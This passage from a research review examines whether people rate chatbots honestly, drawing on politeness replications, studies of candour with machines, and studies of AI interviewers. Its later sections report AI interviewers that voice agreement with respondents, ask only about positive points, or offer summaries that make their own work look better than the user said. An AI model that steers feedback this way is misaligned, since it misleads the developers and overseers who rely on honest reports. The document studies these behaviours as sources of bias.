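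Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula tested whether people shopping online treat the computer or the website as the social actor, since they could be polite to either. In their 2010 experiment with 72 people, changing which computer asked the questions made no significant difference, but changing which website asked them did (d = 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.96). The interval is wide enough to include almost no effect. Still, the idea is relevant to chatbots, because people can use the same assistant on different devices. If they are polite to the assistant, changing the device will not make them more honest.

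The brand may also matter. In an experiment on returning favours, Japanese participants who had received help from one computer also helped a second computer of the same brand, but not one of a different brand. By analogy, people might not answer a satisfaction survey with the chatbot company's logo on it as they would answer one from a neutral third party.

Carolus and colleagues adapted the experiment to smartphones in 2018, with 108 participants. After using a phone supplied by the researchers, people rated it on that phone, on another supplied phone or on their own. Ratings did not differ significantly between the first two groups. The effect size cited for this comparison, 0.015, does not match its confidence interval of −0.31 to 0.62, which has a midpoint of about 0.155. Someone has probably misplaced a decimal point. Either value is far below the effects from 1999.

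People did rate the supplied phone higher when they answered on that phone than when they answered on their own (d = 0.57, interval 0.10 to 1.04). Carolus and colleagues expected this because they thought people feel close to their own phones and are more honest when using them. But people answering on their own phones could also compare the two phones directly. If the supplied phone was slower or less familiar, that comparison could have lowered its ratings even if politeness played no part.

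### A robot that runs its own evaluation

FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, a page in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one replication of the 1999 study, a 2020 robot experiment by Leichtmann and Nitsch. The catalogue records the outcome as failed, even though a humanoid robot should be a good candidate for politeness, since it has a face and a body and shares the room with the person judging it.

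The 107 participants were students with a military background at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. Each sat opposite Pepper, a humanoid robot, and talked with it for about a minute and a half. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours, and said that the bare laboratory walls made it uncomfortable, so it planned to paint them glitter-pink. An operator in another room chose Pepper's phrases and movements from a prepared set.

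Participants then rated how likable Pepper was and how good the conversation had been. Pepper asked one group the questions. For the others, the researchers took Pepper out of the room and used either NAO, a different humanoid robot, or a tablet computer. All three devices read the questions in a computer voice and participants answered aloud. This kept speech constant, which was a clear improvement on comparing a machine with a sheet of paper.

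| Rating out of 5 | Pepper asked | NAO asked | Tablet asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likable Pepper was | 3.05 | 2.78 | 3.09 |
| How good the conversation was | 4.16 | 4.13 | 4.36 |

Ratings were not significantly different when Pepper asked the questions than when NAO or the tablet did. The largest difference in the expected direction was in likability. People rated Pepper as more likable when it asked about itself than when NAO asked, but no more likable than when the tablet asked. They rated the conversation slightly higher when the tablet asked than when Pepper did. Both ratings varied slightly more when Pepper asked than in the other two groups.

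The wording of the questions may have weakened any effect. They referred to "robot 1" even when robot 1 was asking them, and Leichtmann and Nitsch suggest that "How much do you like me?" might have drawn kinder answers. Claude Code's satisfaction question is also in the third person, but no one has tested whether such wording makes people more honest.

### The desktop experiment, thirty years on

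Most of these studies changed the machine as well as the sample, so a failure could mean that the new machine was a poor choice. Heyselaar went back to desktop computers and followed the original scripts, including the facts about American culture and the computer's praise for itself. The 132 participants came from Radboud University's participant pool in the Netherlands and were mostly women in their early twenties. Seventy-four participants gave their ratings on the computer they had used, and 58 on an identical one in the next room.

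Both groups gave an average of 5.7, and the effect size (d) was −0.03. With groups of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.31. The spread of answers did not differ either. Heyselaar concludes that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors and that CASA may apply only to emerging technology. In the early 1990s, students mostly used computers for word processing and email, so a machine that appeared to teach and assess them was new to them.

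The averages also allow another reading, that participants were polite on both computers. Both of Heyselaar's groups scored close to the original same-computer group (5.6) and well above the original group that answered elsewhere (4.5). If politeness had vanished, we might expect both to have scored near the lower figure. Heyselaar mentions that participants may have assumed the two computers shared data through the cloud, and so may have been polite on both. A group answering on paper would have helped to test this, but the replication left that group out. This reading is only a possibility, because it is risky to compare averages from Stanford students and Dutch students three decades apart. It is a more serious possibility for chatbots, whose users have good reason to think that everything they type reaches the same company.

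### What size of effect remains possible

The table gives the main comparisons. A positive d means people judged the machine more kindly when it asked about itself. The intervals for Nass, Hoffmann and Heyselaar are approximations based on the group sizes.

| Study | Machine | People | Compared with | d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues, 1999 | Desktop computer | 30 in each of 2 studies | Identical computer; paper | 1.07 to 2.06 (lowest and highest limits about 0.1 and 3.1) |
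| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2009 | Virtual agent | 63 | Paper in the same room | Competence: 0.66 (0.04 to 1.28); three other scales not significant |
| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula, 2010 | Desktop computer and website | 72 | Different computer; different website | Computer: not significant; website: 0.49 (0.02 to 0.96) |
| Carolus and colleagues, 2018 | Smartphone | 108 | Another supplied phone | Probably 0.155 (−0.31 to 0.62) |
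| | | | Participant's own phone | 0.57 (0.10 to 1.04) |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch, 2020 | Pepper robot | 107 | NAO robot | Likability: 0.41 (−0.07 to 0.88); conversation: 0.07 (−0.40 to 0.54) |
| | | | Tablet | Likability: −0.06 (−0.54 to 0.41); conversation: −0.38 (−0.86 to 0.10) |
| Heyselaar, 2023 | Desktop computer | 132 | Identical computer | −0.03 (−0.37 to 0.31) |

The robot study found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a modest effect, since the interval for its likability comparison with NAO reaches 0.88. Leichtmann and Nitsch had planned the study to detect a medium to large effect, and calculate that they would have needed 222 people to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology.

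The three largest studies each compared a machine that asked about itself with another machine of a similar kind. Weighting the studies by precision and averaging the two robot ratings gives a combined d of about 0.09 (interval −0.15 to 0.33). This rough calculation assumes that phones, robots and desktop computers share one true effect, which they may not, and it leaves out Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula's null result for computers. Even so, it makes an average effect anywhere near 1 very unlikely for devices like these.

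An effect of 0.3 standard deviations remains possible, and that would matter. If star ratings have a standard deviation of one star, it would raise the average by 0.3 stars. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant may be looking for a smaller difference than that.

### Other explanations for the results

Heyselaar's explanation is that people are polite to new technology and stop once they get used to it. Novelty may contribute to the effect, but it can't be enough, because two earlier studies found no reliable politeness toward machines that were presumably new to most participants. None of Goldstein's participants had used a handheld computer before, and only 5 of the 107 people in Munich had taken part in a robot experiment.

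A ceiling effect could hide politeness, because someone who already thinks a conversation deserves 5 out of 5 can't rate it higher to be kind. In Munich, the conversation averaged more than 4 out of 5 in every group, which left little room to inflate the ratings. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the likability ratings, though, which averaged around 3. Leichtmann and Nitsch suggest that a conversation with a few mistakes might have been a better test, because people rarely need to be tactful about something that went well. Politeness would likewise distort a chatbot's rating only if the user had something to complain about.

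People might also be thinking of the humans who built the machine. Participants in a university laboratory can guess that the researchers care about their robot, and the Munich students had heard that they were testing a newly developed conversation algorithm. They were asked afterwards how much they had thought of the programmer who might see their ratings, and averaged 2.5 on a five-point scale. They averaged 3.3 for "the human behind the machine". Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, ruled out thoughts of the programmer as an explanation for the kinder ratings of Max.

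A rating will be too high whether someone is sparing the chatbot or its engineers, but the remedy would differ. Asking the question on a plain form instead of through the chatbot might help people who feel awkward about criticising the chatbot, but not those who are being kind to the company's staff, since the staff will read the form too.

Habit is a simpler explanation than either. People say "fine, thanks" to a waiter before they have considered the food, and may answer anything that asks a question in words the same way. This is close to what Reeves and Nass propose, and it would account for the participants' denials. But a habit this automatic should also have appeared in Heyselaar's experiment, unless people have since learned a different habit for computers. A revised version of CASA, described in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, allows for this.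 In this version, people who spend a lot of time with machines may develop social scripts specific to machines, which replace the ones they use with other people. On that view, the answer for chatbots depends on their users' habits and could change within a few years.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI agents, notes that politeness also differs between cultures. The experiments whose samples are known mostly used students in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. In Bangalore, rickshaw drivers chose a visibly worse video more often when it was a foreign researcher's than when it was a local researcher's, so an effect that is small in Nijmegen or Munich may be larger elsewhere.

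### Voice assistants and language models

The most recent evidence that people are polite to machines comes from *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022). Participants talked to an Amazon Echo, which then responded politely, blamed them for a failed interaction, or apologised and took the blame. They evaluated the Echo aloud to the device itself, and then again in an online questionnaire on a separate computer. The 100 people in the final sample evaluated the Echo more favourably when speaking to it than in the questionnaire.

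Because the same people gave both evaluations, differences between individuals cannot explain the gap. But people evaluated the Echo first, by speaking, and then the computer, on a screen, so the order or the way they answered could explain it. Saying "two out of seven" out loud may feel harsher than clicking on a two, whoever is listening. A second evaluation a few minutes later may be more critical because people have had time to think about what went wrong. Half the sample had never used a voice assistant, which would fit the novelty explanation.

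The Echo in this study ran a scripted program, not a language model. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a language model ask one group to judge it while a neutral source asked another group the same questions. This gap is surprising, because any company with a chatbot could run such an experiment at little cost.

Researchers still rely on CASA. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls it a useful theoretical basis for studying politeness between people and AI. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* acknowledges the failed desktop replication but expects CASA to apply to language models, because they are still emerging and give more advanced social cues than a desktop computer. The second reason is stronger. A chatbot holds a conversation, responds to what the user has just written, and does work that people used to do, and CASA's supporters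 regard all three as triggers for politeness. The first reason is weakening because more than a billion people now use AI and its novelty is wearing off quickly.

However, more cues do not always produce more politeness. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger added pictures and voices to automated surveys in three experiments, each with more than 1,000 people, and found only one very small effect on how much people tried to look good. Those experiments concerned what people admit about themselves rather than how they rate a machine, but they still give us reason not to assume that a friendlier interface must distort the answers.

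### Indirect evidence from people using AI

Several recent studies recorded what people say to or about an AI without varying who asked. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents knew they were dealing with an AI and rated it above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, motivating, clear and impartial, and, by a smaller margin, compassionate. Either good interviewing or respondents' courtesy would produce such ratings, so they do little to show which was responsible.

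*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) supports the idea that people are frank with machines. An AI co-host asked participants during an online meeting how the meeting was going, and they reported answering honestly. The researchers concluded that people can give critical feedback to an AI agent with little discomfort. But the questions were about the meeting, so an honest answer might have offended the other people present, not the AI. The participants' own reports are also not strong evidence that they were honest, especially since participants in the 1999 experiments denied being polite while giving kinder ratings.

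More suggestive evidence comes from *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study in which AI systems interviewed 450 people on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and using generative AI at work. Five AI interviewers, all built on the same small language model, each questioned 30 people per topic for up to half an hour. Participants could press a button to report an uncomfortable question, and they filled in a survey afterwards.

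To learn why some people felt uncomfortable, Ivey and colleagues read the eight interviews with the lowest comfort ratings for each interviewer. People reluctant to talk about sensitive subjects such as discrimination often used the report button or left a note in the survey instead of telling the interviewer. Simulated participants, played by a language model, tended to state their discomfort openly. A developer who read only the human transcripts would have missed some complaints.

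This could be politeness, but the button was there for this purpose and may simply have been the most effective way to complain. Pressing it instructed the interviewer to change the subject and sent a record to the researchers. The evidence comes from 40 interviews picked for being uncomfortable, with no human interviewer for comparison.

The same participants also complained bluntly during the interview about repetition, the most common cause of a poor experience. One told the interviewer, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question". Perhaps people speak up when the machine is plainly wasting their time but hold back when a complaint would expose something about themselves. If so, their silence about sensitive questions has more to do with privacy than with kindness towards the interviewer.

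Everyday conversations with chatbots contain little courtesy of any kind. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from two weeks in April and May 2026. An AI system sorted them by the user's tone:

| Tone | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Blunt (terse requests, with no softening or acknowledgement) | 81.5% |
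| Neutral | 11.6% |
| Polite (for example, "please", "thank you" or appreciation) | 5.6% |
| Rude | 0.9% |
| Deferential | 0.4% |

Only about 6% of users' conversations were polite or deferential. Similarly, in an earlier diary study described by Schneider, fewer than half of 19 Amazon Echo owners reported saying things like "please" or "thanks" to the device. The exact shares in the Claude data are uncertain because the researchers refined each category on just ten sample conversations from another dataset. But even a large error would leave polite conversations in the minority.

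If people were as automatically polite to machines as Reeves and Nass suggest, politeness should appear more often in a quarter of a million conversations. But users' tone during a task may be a poor guide to the ratings they give afterwards. Someone who wants a shorter letter gains nothing from tact, and gets a worse letter by pretending to like the long one. Once the letter is finished and the chatbot asks how it did, the user no longer benefits from complaining honestly and loses nothing by being kind. So someone who typed "shorter" three times without a "please" may still pick four stars instead of three.

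## Are people more candid with a machine than with a person?

When the subject is something embarrassing about themselves, people are usually more candid with a machine than with a human interviewer. Studies going back to 1969 support this, but they provide much less evidence on whether people are also more candid about the machine itself.

People often shade their answers because the listener might think less of them. A web form removes the listener, but it can't ask "What happened next?" when an answer is vague. The case for AI interviewers is that they could in principle combine the privacy of a form with the follow-up questions of a conversation, which would reduce social desirability bias without losing detail.

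### Computer forms

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments that compared a computer with a face-to-face interview or a paper form. Most of the questions were about personal matters such as mental health or drug use. People disclosed more on the computer, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.39). Without six studies that had outlying results, the average was 0.21.

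People disclosed more to a computer than in face-to-face interviews, by 0.62 standard deviations, so about 73% of those interviewed disclosed less than the average person at a computer. The computer's advantage over paper forms was only 0.20 standard deviations. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from removing the interviewer, which a paper form also does.

The advantage was also larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16). Weisband and Kiesler give product satisfaction as an example of a less sensitive subject, so the smaller figure would apply to a question about a chatbot's performance.

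The effect shrank over time, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991, and lower still in 1992 to 1994. Weisband and Kiesler had expected a decline because people new to computers might not realise the risks of confiding in one. But the effect was no smaller for students, who presumably knew computers better, than for other adults. Another possible explanation is that computer forms had come to look more like ordinary questionnaires.

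In 1999, Richman and colleagues pooled 61 studies of how much people distorted their answers to look good. They found almost no overall difference between computer and paper questionnaires, although people distorted their answers less on computers when they were alone and could go back to earlier answers. Later researchers combined 460 results on sensitive behaviour, from more than 125,000 people, and found that people admitted to more on computers than on paper. There is good evidence that people are more candid with a computer than with a human interviewer, but the computer's advantage over a paper form is small and may be limited to sensitive subjects.

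### Believing that nobody is listening

A form differs from an interviewer in many ways at once, since it has no face, voice or body. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues kept the face, voice and body the same and changed what people believed about who was listening.

The researchers recruited 239 people through Craigslist, an American classified-ads site, for a health-screening interview with a virtual human, an animated woman on a screen who spoke, nodded and expressed sympathy. She started with easy questions, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with cheerful subjects such as what the person was most proud of.

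The researchers told some participants that a computer program ran the conversation. They told the others that the virtual human was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. Regardless of what they told participants, the researchers had software choose the virtual human's responses in some sessions and a hidden operator choose them in others.

Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires about how easy the system was to use and how much they had feared the interviewer would think badly of them. They also completed a standard test of impression management, which detects people who describe themselves in implausibly flattering terms.

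| Average score | Told that a computer was in control | Told that a person was in control | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a bad opinion | 16.5 | 18.6 | 0.03 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 0.05 |
| Ease of using the system | 72.5 | 68.5 | 0.075 |

People who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid and presented themselves less flatteringly. Whether a person was really in control made no difference to either score. One participant who had heard about the people in the next room said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

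These effects are modest. Gratch and colleagues give the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but their test statistic implies about 0.4. They also dropped more than a third of the participants, many for answering incorrectly when asked who controlled the virtual human. Dropping people after random assignment can leave groups that differ in other ways.

The questionnaires also measured how willing people felt to disclose things, not what they disclosed. A journal article by the same group covered disclosure itself. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, people spoke more honestly and openly when they believed only the computer was listening.

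In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) directly observed forty students in California as they answered ten questions in a mock job interview. All the students heard the same recorded voice, distorted so that it could pass for a person or a machine. The researchers told half of them that the interviewer was human and the other half that it was an artificially intelligent program.

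A hidden camera filmed the students' reactions. They smiled during about 13% of the questions when they thought the interviewer was human, and 8% when they thought it was a computer. They also filled silences more often with the supposed human (47% against 28%). Aharoni and Fridlund interpret this as an effort to engage or appease someone whose opinion counted. The students apparently made less of this effort with the computer, although it was also supposed to decide who got the job.

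### Faces and voices on a questionnaire

If people are more candid with a machine because nobody is judging them, giving a questionnaire a face might make them less candid. The three large experiments mentioned earlier, reported in *Humanizing self-administered surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2003), showed little sign of this.

*Social Presence in Web Surveys* describes a web experiment with 3,047 people. Some saw a photograph of a male researcher, some saw a female researcher, and the rest saw only the study's logo. The experiment also varied the questionnaire's wording. One version used the respondent's name and the word "I", and sometimes repeated back earlier answers, while the other was impersonal.

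The questionnaire asked about seven embarrassing matters, including being overweight, using cocaine and failing to vote. People admitted to an average of 3.30 of them in the personal version and 3.27 in the impersonal one. The photographs made no significant difference to the total either.

The photographs slightly affected opinions about the roles of men and women. People who saw the female researcher gave the most egalitarian answers, and those who saw the male researcher gave the least egalitarian. The gap was about 0.12 standard deviations, too small to detect without a very large sample. Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that the picture may have brought women to mind, in which case politeness would not explain the difference.

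A photograph and some friendly phrases are much weaker cues than a conversation. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites work by Rhim and colleagues in which people disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot but also showed slightly more social desirability bias. So people may tell such a chatbot more while still choosing what to say based on how it makes them look.

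The effect may also change with repeated use. Gratch and colleagues mention a study by Vardoulakis in which patients gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves to a virtual human over time, while patients using a text-based system gave less flattering ones. Regular users of a chatbot might also start trying to make a good impression, particularly if it remembers earlier conversations.

### Interviews by language models

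Several recent studies have compared language models with human interviewers. Most measured the length, detail or usefulness of the answers, and few checked whether people admit more to a model.

The largest comparison comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports that they were also 17% more likely to start the job and still be there after 30 days.

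These results suggest that the AI obtained better information, since the extra people hired did not leave sooner. But applicants may have explained their strengths more clearly without being more candid about their weaknesses. They all wanted a job, so they had good reason to present themselves well to either interviewer.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) asked 41 university students about a more awkward subject, the times they had needed academic help, including times they had not asked for it. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a small language model or a trained human interviewer, both using the same text chat. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected 65% more text.

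The AI's interviews averaged 3.6 on a five-point scale of how specific the answers were, and the human interviews averaged 3.8. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students who talked to the AI used a button to skip questions, and none of the 21 who talked to a person did.

Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing to answer a machine may have fewer social consequences. If so, what makes people willing to tell a machine something embarrassing also makes them willing to skip its questions. The students may also have been tired of the AI's many follow-up questions, and only five people skipped, too few to tell which explanation is right.

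In *MimiTalk* (2025), ten researchers conducted both human and AI interviews, and the AI interviews seemed to encourage franker talk about academic integrity. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most people said they were at least as comfortable discussing finances, crime and violence with an AI as with a person. Comfort makes candour more likely but doesn't prove it. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, 571 people talked to an AI about migration, a subject on which many might hide their views, but the study had no human interviewer for comparison.

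The evidence is better on whether people admit more to a chatbot than to a web form. *Chatting about the unaccepted* (2023) randomly assigned 193 people in the Netherlands to a web survey or a chatbot on Skype, and asked them every day for two weeks about their use of news sources they thought others would disapprove of. People reported such sources more often to the chatbot, though it followed fixed rules and was not a language model. The researchers had expected people to confide in it because it felt more present, intimate or enjoyable, but none of these explained the difference.

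More candid answers aren't always more useful. Causal Map's *People are often more candid with machines than with other people. Why?* (2025) describes a hiring study by Dukanovic and Krpan that compared a chatbot's assessment of personality with traditional tests. The chatbot's results showed less social desirability bias but had lower predictive validity, meaning they were worse at predicting the outcomes the tests were meant to predict.

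### Candour about oneself and candour about the listener

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people reveal about themselves, whereas an AI that asks "How did I do?" needs them to be candid about the AI. People who admit to heavy drinking risk less disapproval if the listener seems unable to judge them. But that inability doesn't remove the worry that criticising the AI's work will hurt its feelings or annoy its owner.

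Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write to his landlord about unpaid rent. He tells it that he gambled the money away, which he has never told his wife and would not tell an adviser at a housing charity. The chatbot's letter gets the terms of his lease wrong, and he has to rewrite half of it. When the chatbot asks how it did, he types "Brilliant, thank you" and doesn't mention the mistakes.

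The same thing could happen across many users. Imagine 100 people who get help with such letters, of whom 40 have gambled away their rent and 40 are unhappy with the letter:

| | Would tell a human adviser | Would tell the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the gambling (out of 40) | 10 | 30 |
| Criticise the letter (out of 40) | 15 | 15 |

In this invented case, three times as many people admit the gambling to the chatbot as to the adviser, but the chatbot receives no more criticism than the adviser would. A developer who concluded from these admissions that users speak freely would miss 25 of the 40 complaints.

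The virtual-human experiment is a real but weaker example. People who believed a computer was in control were less concerned about looking good, yet they rated the system slightly higher. Gratch and colleagues suggest that people may have transferred their feeling of safety to the system, or found it more impressive because they thought it was automatic. The difference could also be due to chance, so kindness may not be the reason for the higher ratings.

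Participants in that experiment were able to criticise the machine. The automatic version made more mistakes than the version with a hidden operator, and people rated it clearly lower for ease of use (67 against 74). But they did so on a questionnaire after the conversation, so the experiment can't show what they would have told the virtual human if it had asked.

The students in California who thought their interviewer was a computer made less effort to please it than those who thought it was a person, but the two groups' ratings of the interviewer's competence and likability did not differ reliably. It is still reasonable to expect both kinds of candour to rise together, since people who don't care about pleasing a machine have little reason to flatter it. The study was too small to rule out a difference, and the experimenter handed out the rating form, so the students were not giving their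 opinions directly to the interviewer.

The students' ratings did depend on whether they had got the job. Those who got it found the interviewer more likable and more expert, whether or not they thought it was human. Users might similarly rate a chatbot highly because it praised their business plan. They would be sincere, so making them more candid would not correct the rating.

Applicants in the hiring experiment also judged their interviewer. They rated the quality of the interview and the recruiter similarly whether the recruiter was human or AI, but according to Chicago Booth, they reported half as much gender discrimination after an AI interview. The AI may well have treated men and women more equally. Applicants may also have been slower to suspect a machine of discrimination, or they may have worried that a complaint would reach the firm deciding whether to hire them, which could make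 them careful even if they didn't care about the machine's feelings.

### When the company can read the transcript

If people confide in machines because nobody is listening, knowing that the company can read the conversation might cancel the gain.

How candid people are seems to depend on when someone else will see their answers. In the virtual-human experiment, the supposed operator was watching live. Gratch and colleagues also describe a survey method in which respondents write down an answer and seal it in an envelope, so the interviewer never sees it. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know that someone will open the envelope later. A company employee who might read a transcript next month is more like the person who opens the envelope than the operator watching live.

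Sealed survey answers rarely have consequences for the respondent. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) studied American service members who had just returned from Afghanistan. The service members reported more symptoms to a virtual human than on either the official health form, which becomes part of their military record, or an anonymous version of it, so escaping the official record was probably not the only reason. A conversation with a chatbot under the user's own name is more like the official form, especially if an employer or insurer runs the chatbot.

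Causal Map, which sells AI interviewing, argues that people who suspect monitoring may become more guarded with an AI than with a person they trust. This is plausible, but the company cites no experiment that tested it. Knowing the risks also does not always make people cautious. Weisband and Kiesler cite a study in which computer scientists, who should have known best where their answers went, disclosed even more on a computer than other people did.

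The possibility that a stranger will read the transcript later probably reduces the gain in candour about oneself without removing it, unless the reader can identify the user and act on the information. The same possibility could make users more or less candid about the chatbot. A user who feels sorry for the engineers may soften a complaint if they are going to read it, while one who wants the fault fixed has more reason to describe it fully. If the man with the rent arrears knew that the company's staff would read the conversation, he might leave out the gambling but finally mention that the letter was wrong.

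## How does an AI interviewer's own behaviour change what people say?

An AI interviewer can change people's answers even when they feel no need to be polite to it. Unlike a five-star rating form, it may agree with an opinion the respondent is still forming, offer a summary that is easier to accept than to correct, or ask for reasons that lead the respondent to a different view. Most experiments on these effects used questions about politics, films or work rather than the AI itself, so applying their results to an AI that asks people to judge it is an inference.

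### Agreeing with the respondent

Language models sometimes suggest a reply when they follow up on an answer, as an early study showed. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023) used three chatbots to ask 399 employees of a large technology company how much it mattered that AI systems respect values such as safety. One chatbot followed every answer with the same two requests, to elaborate and to give an example. The other two used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write follow-up questions tailored to each answer.

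Some of those probes contained an opinion. One began with "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias" before asking a question. This often happened when the chatbot acknowledged what the person had just said, which a good interviewer is supposed to do. Two researchers coded a tenth of the conversations and found that in about 11% of the segments, either the chatbot made a biased remark or the participant was clearly writing for a bot.

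Cuevas and colleagues recorded the behaviour but did not test whether it changed what people said next. It could do so by making some replies more awkward to give. For example, an employee who was about to add that a little bias is unavoidable would then have to contradict the interviewer as well as qualify their own answer.

Later models behaved the same way. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice interviewer built on GPT-4o questioned 15 university students about their use of AI. One student suggested that companies might use AI to generate data and to simulate tasks for new employees. The interviewer called these great examples, added that AI could speed up learning and improve accuracy, and asked about possible downsides. When the student described some, the interviewer agreed with those too.

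Zhang and colleagues distinguish praise for a respondent's effort from support for the respondent's claim. Telling someone that an example is useful encourages them to keep talking, but telling them that AI really does improve accuracy gives them an opinion they may not have held. The AI interviewer in their study did both, often in the same turn. No participant called this disruptive, though one said the bot had "spun its own, I guess, bias". The study had no neutral interviewer for comparison, so it can't show how far the students' answers moved.

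A chatbot asking about its own work could lead people in the same way without praising itself. Suppose a user says that a summary of a report was "fairly useful", and the chatbot replies, "I'm glad it helped! Which part was most useful?" The question is friendly and specific, but the chatbot has asked only about good points. If the user meant "fairly useful, but I had to check every figure", they may never mention the checking.

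### Proposing a summary

Interviewers sometimes tell respondents how they understood an answer and ask whether that is right. Qualitative researchers value this because it lets respondents correct a misreading, but it only works if respondents do so.

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a survey of 1,800 Americans in July 2024. For about 600 of them, a chatbot sorted each written answer into a category and asked for confirmation. If someone wrote that groceries were too expensive, for example, it might ask whether they meant the cost of living. The chatbot used a model from the old GPT-3 family and was given only the category names, so it made many mistakes.

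Afterwards, three human coders categorised a sample of 100 answers to each question. The table shows how often respondents accepted the chatbot's category and how often most of the coders agreed with it.

| What the chatbot categorised | Respondents accepted | Human coders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy was good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
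| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Respondents accepted almost everything, however well or badly the chatbot had done. They rejected only 7 of every 100 news categories, while the coders would have rejected 39 if their sample was typical. In that case, respondents accepted at least 32 of the 39 categories that the coders thought were wrong.

Some of this gap may arise because respondents know what they meant, while coders see only what they typed. But this is unlikely to explain all of it, since the coders found that 10–40% of answers fitted none of the categories, while respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time. Barari and colleagues conclude that acquiescence inflated the chatbot's apparent accuracy. Convenience may also have contributed, because respondents who said "no" had to choose another category.

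The damage to the survey as a whole seems to have been modest. The mix of categories resembled the mix among people who had answered in other ways, and people who did reject a category often chose a similar one. There is also no reason to expect a chatbot's errors to favour either of two news outlets it confuses.

Feedback about the chatbot itself is riskier, because a mistaken summary can make the chatbot look better than the user said it was. For example, a user might say that a travel plan was well organised but that two of the hotels had closed down. If the chatbot asks, "So the plan worked well apart from a couple of details?" and the user says yes, the record now contains a favourable summary that the user has approved, which looks like better evidence than the original complaint. The survey did not test whether current models tilt their summaries this way, which is a separate question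 from acquiescence.

Correcting a summary also takes persistence. One of the chatbots in the 2023 study ended by summarising the conversation and asking people to confirm or contest the summary. One participant complained that the chatbot still left out one of their most important points after they had prompted it twice.

### Explaining a view before giving it

People answer a survey question from whatever comes to mind, and an interview changes what comes to mind. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,243 Americans in December 2024. Participants used a seven-point scale to answer whether undocumented immigrants who meet certain requirements should have a way to stay legally, and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the country.

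The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. The first only answered the two questions. The second answered each question and then explained their answer in a text box. The third answered each question and then discussed the topic with an AI interviewer, the fourth had the discussion before answering, and the fifth had only the discussion. Later in the survey, everyone answered the two questions on the scale, most of them for the second time.

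| Effect | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer when the AI interview came first | 0.35 points more supportive (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57) | No such shift |
| Extra people who later changed their answer, after an AI interview | 13 in 100 | 8 in 100 |
| Extra people who later changed their answer, after a text box | 6 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Movement away from the middle of the scale, after an AI interview | 0.064 points | 0.045 points |
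| Movement away from the middle of the scale, after a text box | 0.057 points | 0.024 points |

The last four rows compare each group with people who only answered the questions. For the text box, chance could explain the movement away from the middle on both topics and the extra changes of mind about tariffs.

The clearest shift in opinion was on immigration, at 0.35 points. This is about 0.18 standard deviations, similar to the average effect of telling people a study's hypothesis. Answers about tariffs did not change, so these results don't show that AI interviews make people more liberal.

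The cause of the shift is also unclear. The group that talked to the AI first began with an open question, and the wording just before the scale reminded them that they had "thought it through". The AI also had instructions to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments that might change their minds, which could itself prompt second thoughts. No group wrote out its reasons without an AI before answering, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of thinking.

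Ohio State University's press release about the study, *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), reports that the interviews polarised people slightly but leaves out the larger shift on immigration. The polarisation averaged only 0.064 points, about what would result if six people in every 100 moved one step further from the middle and nobody else moved. The text box produced almost the same shift on immigration, so the AI may have had little to do with it.

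There is better evidence that the AI made people's answers less stable. On immigration, the increase in people changing their answer was about twice as large after talking to the AI as after filling in the text box. The AI also drew out more reasons, and someone who has just listed four reasons has more to reconsider than someone who listed two or three.

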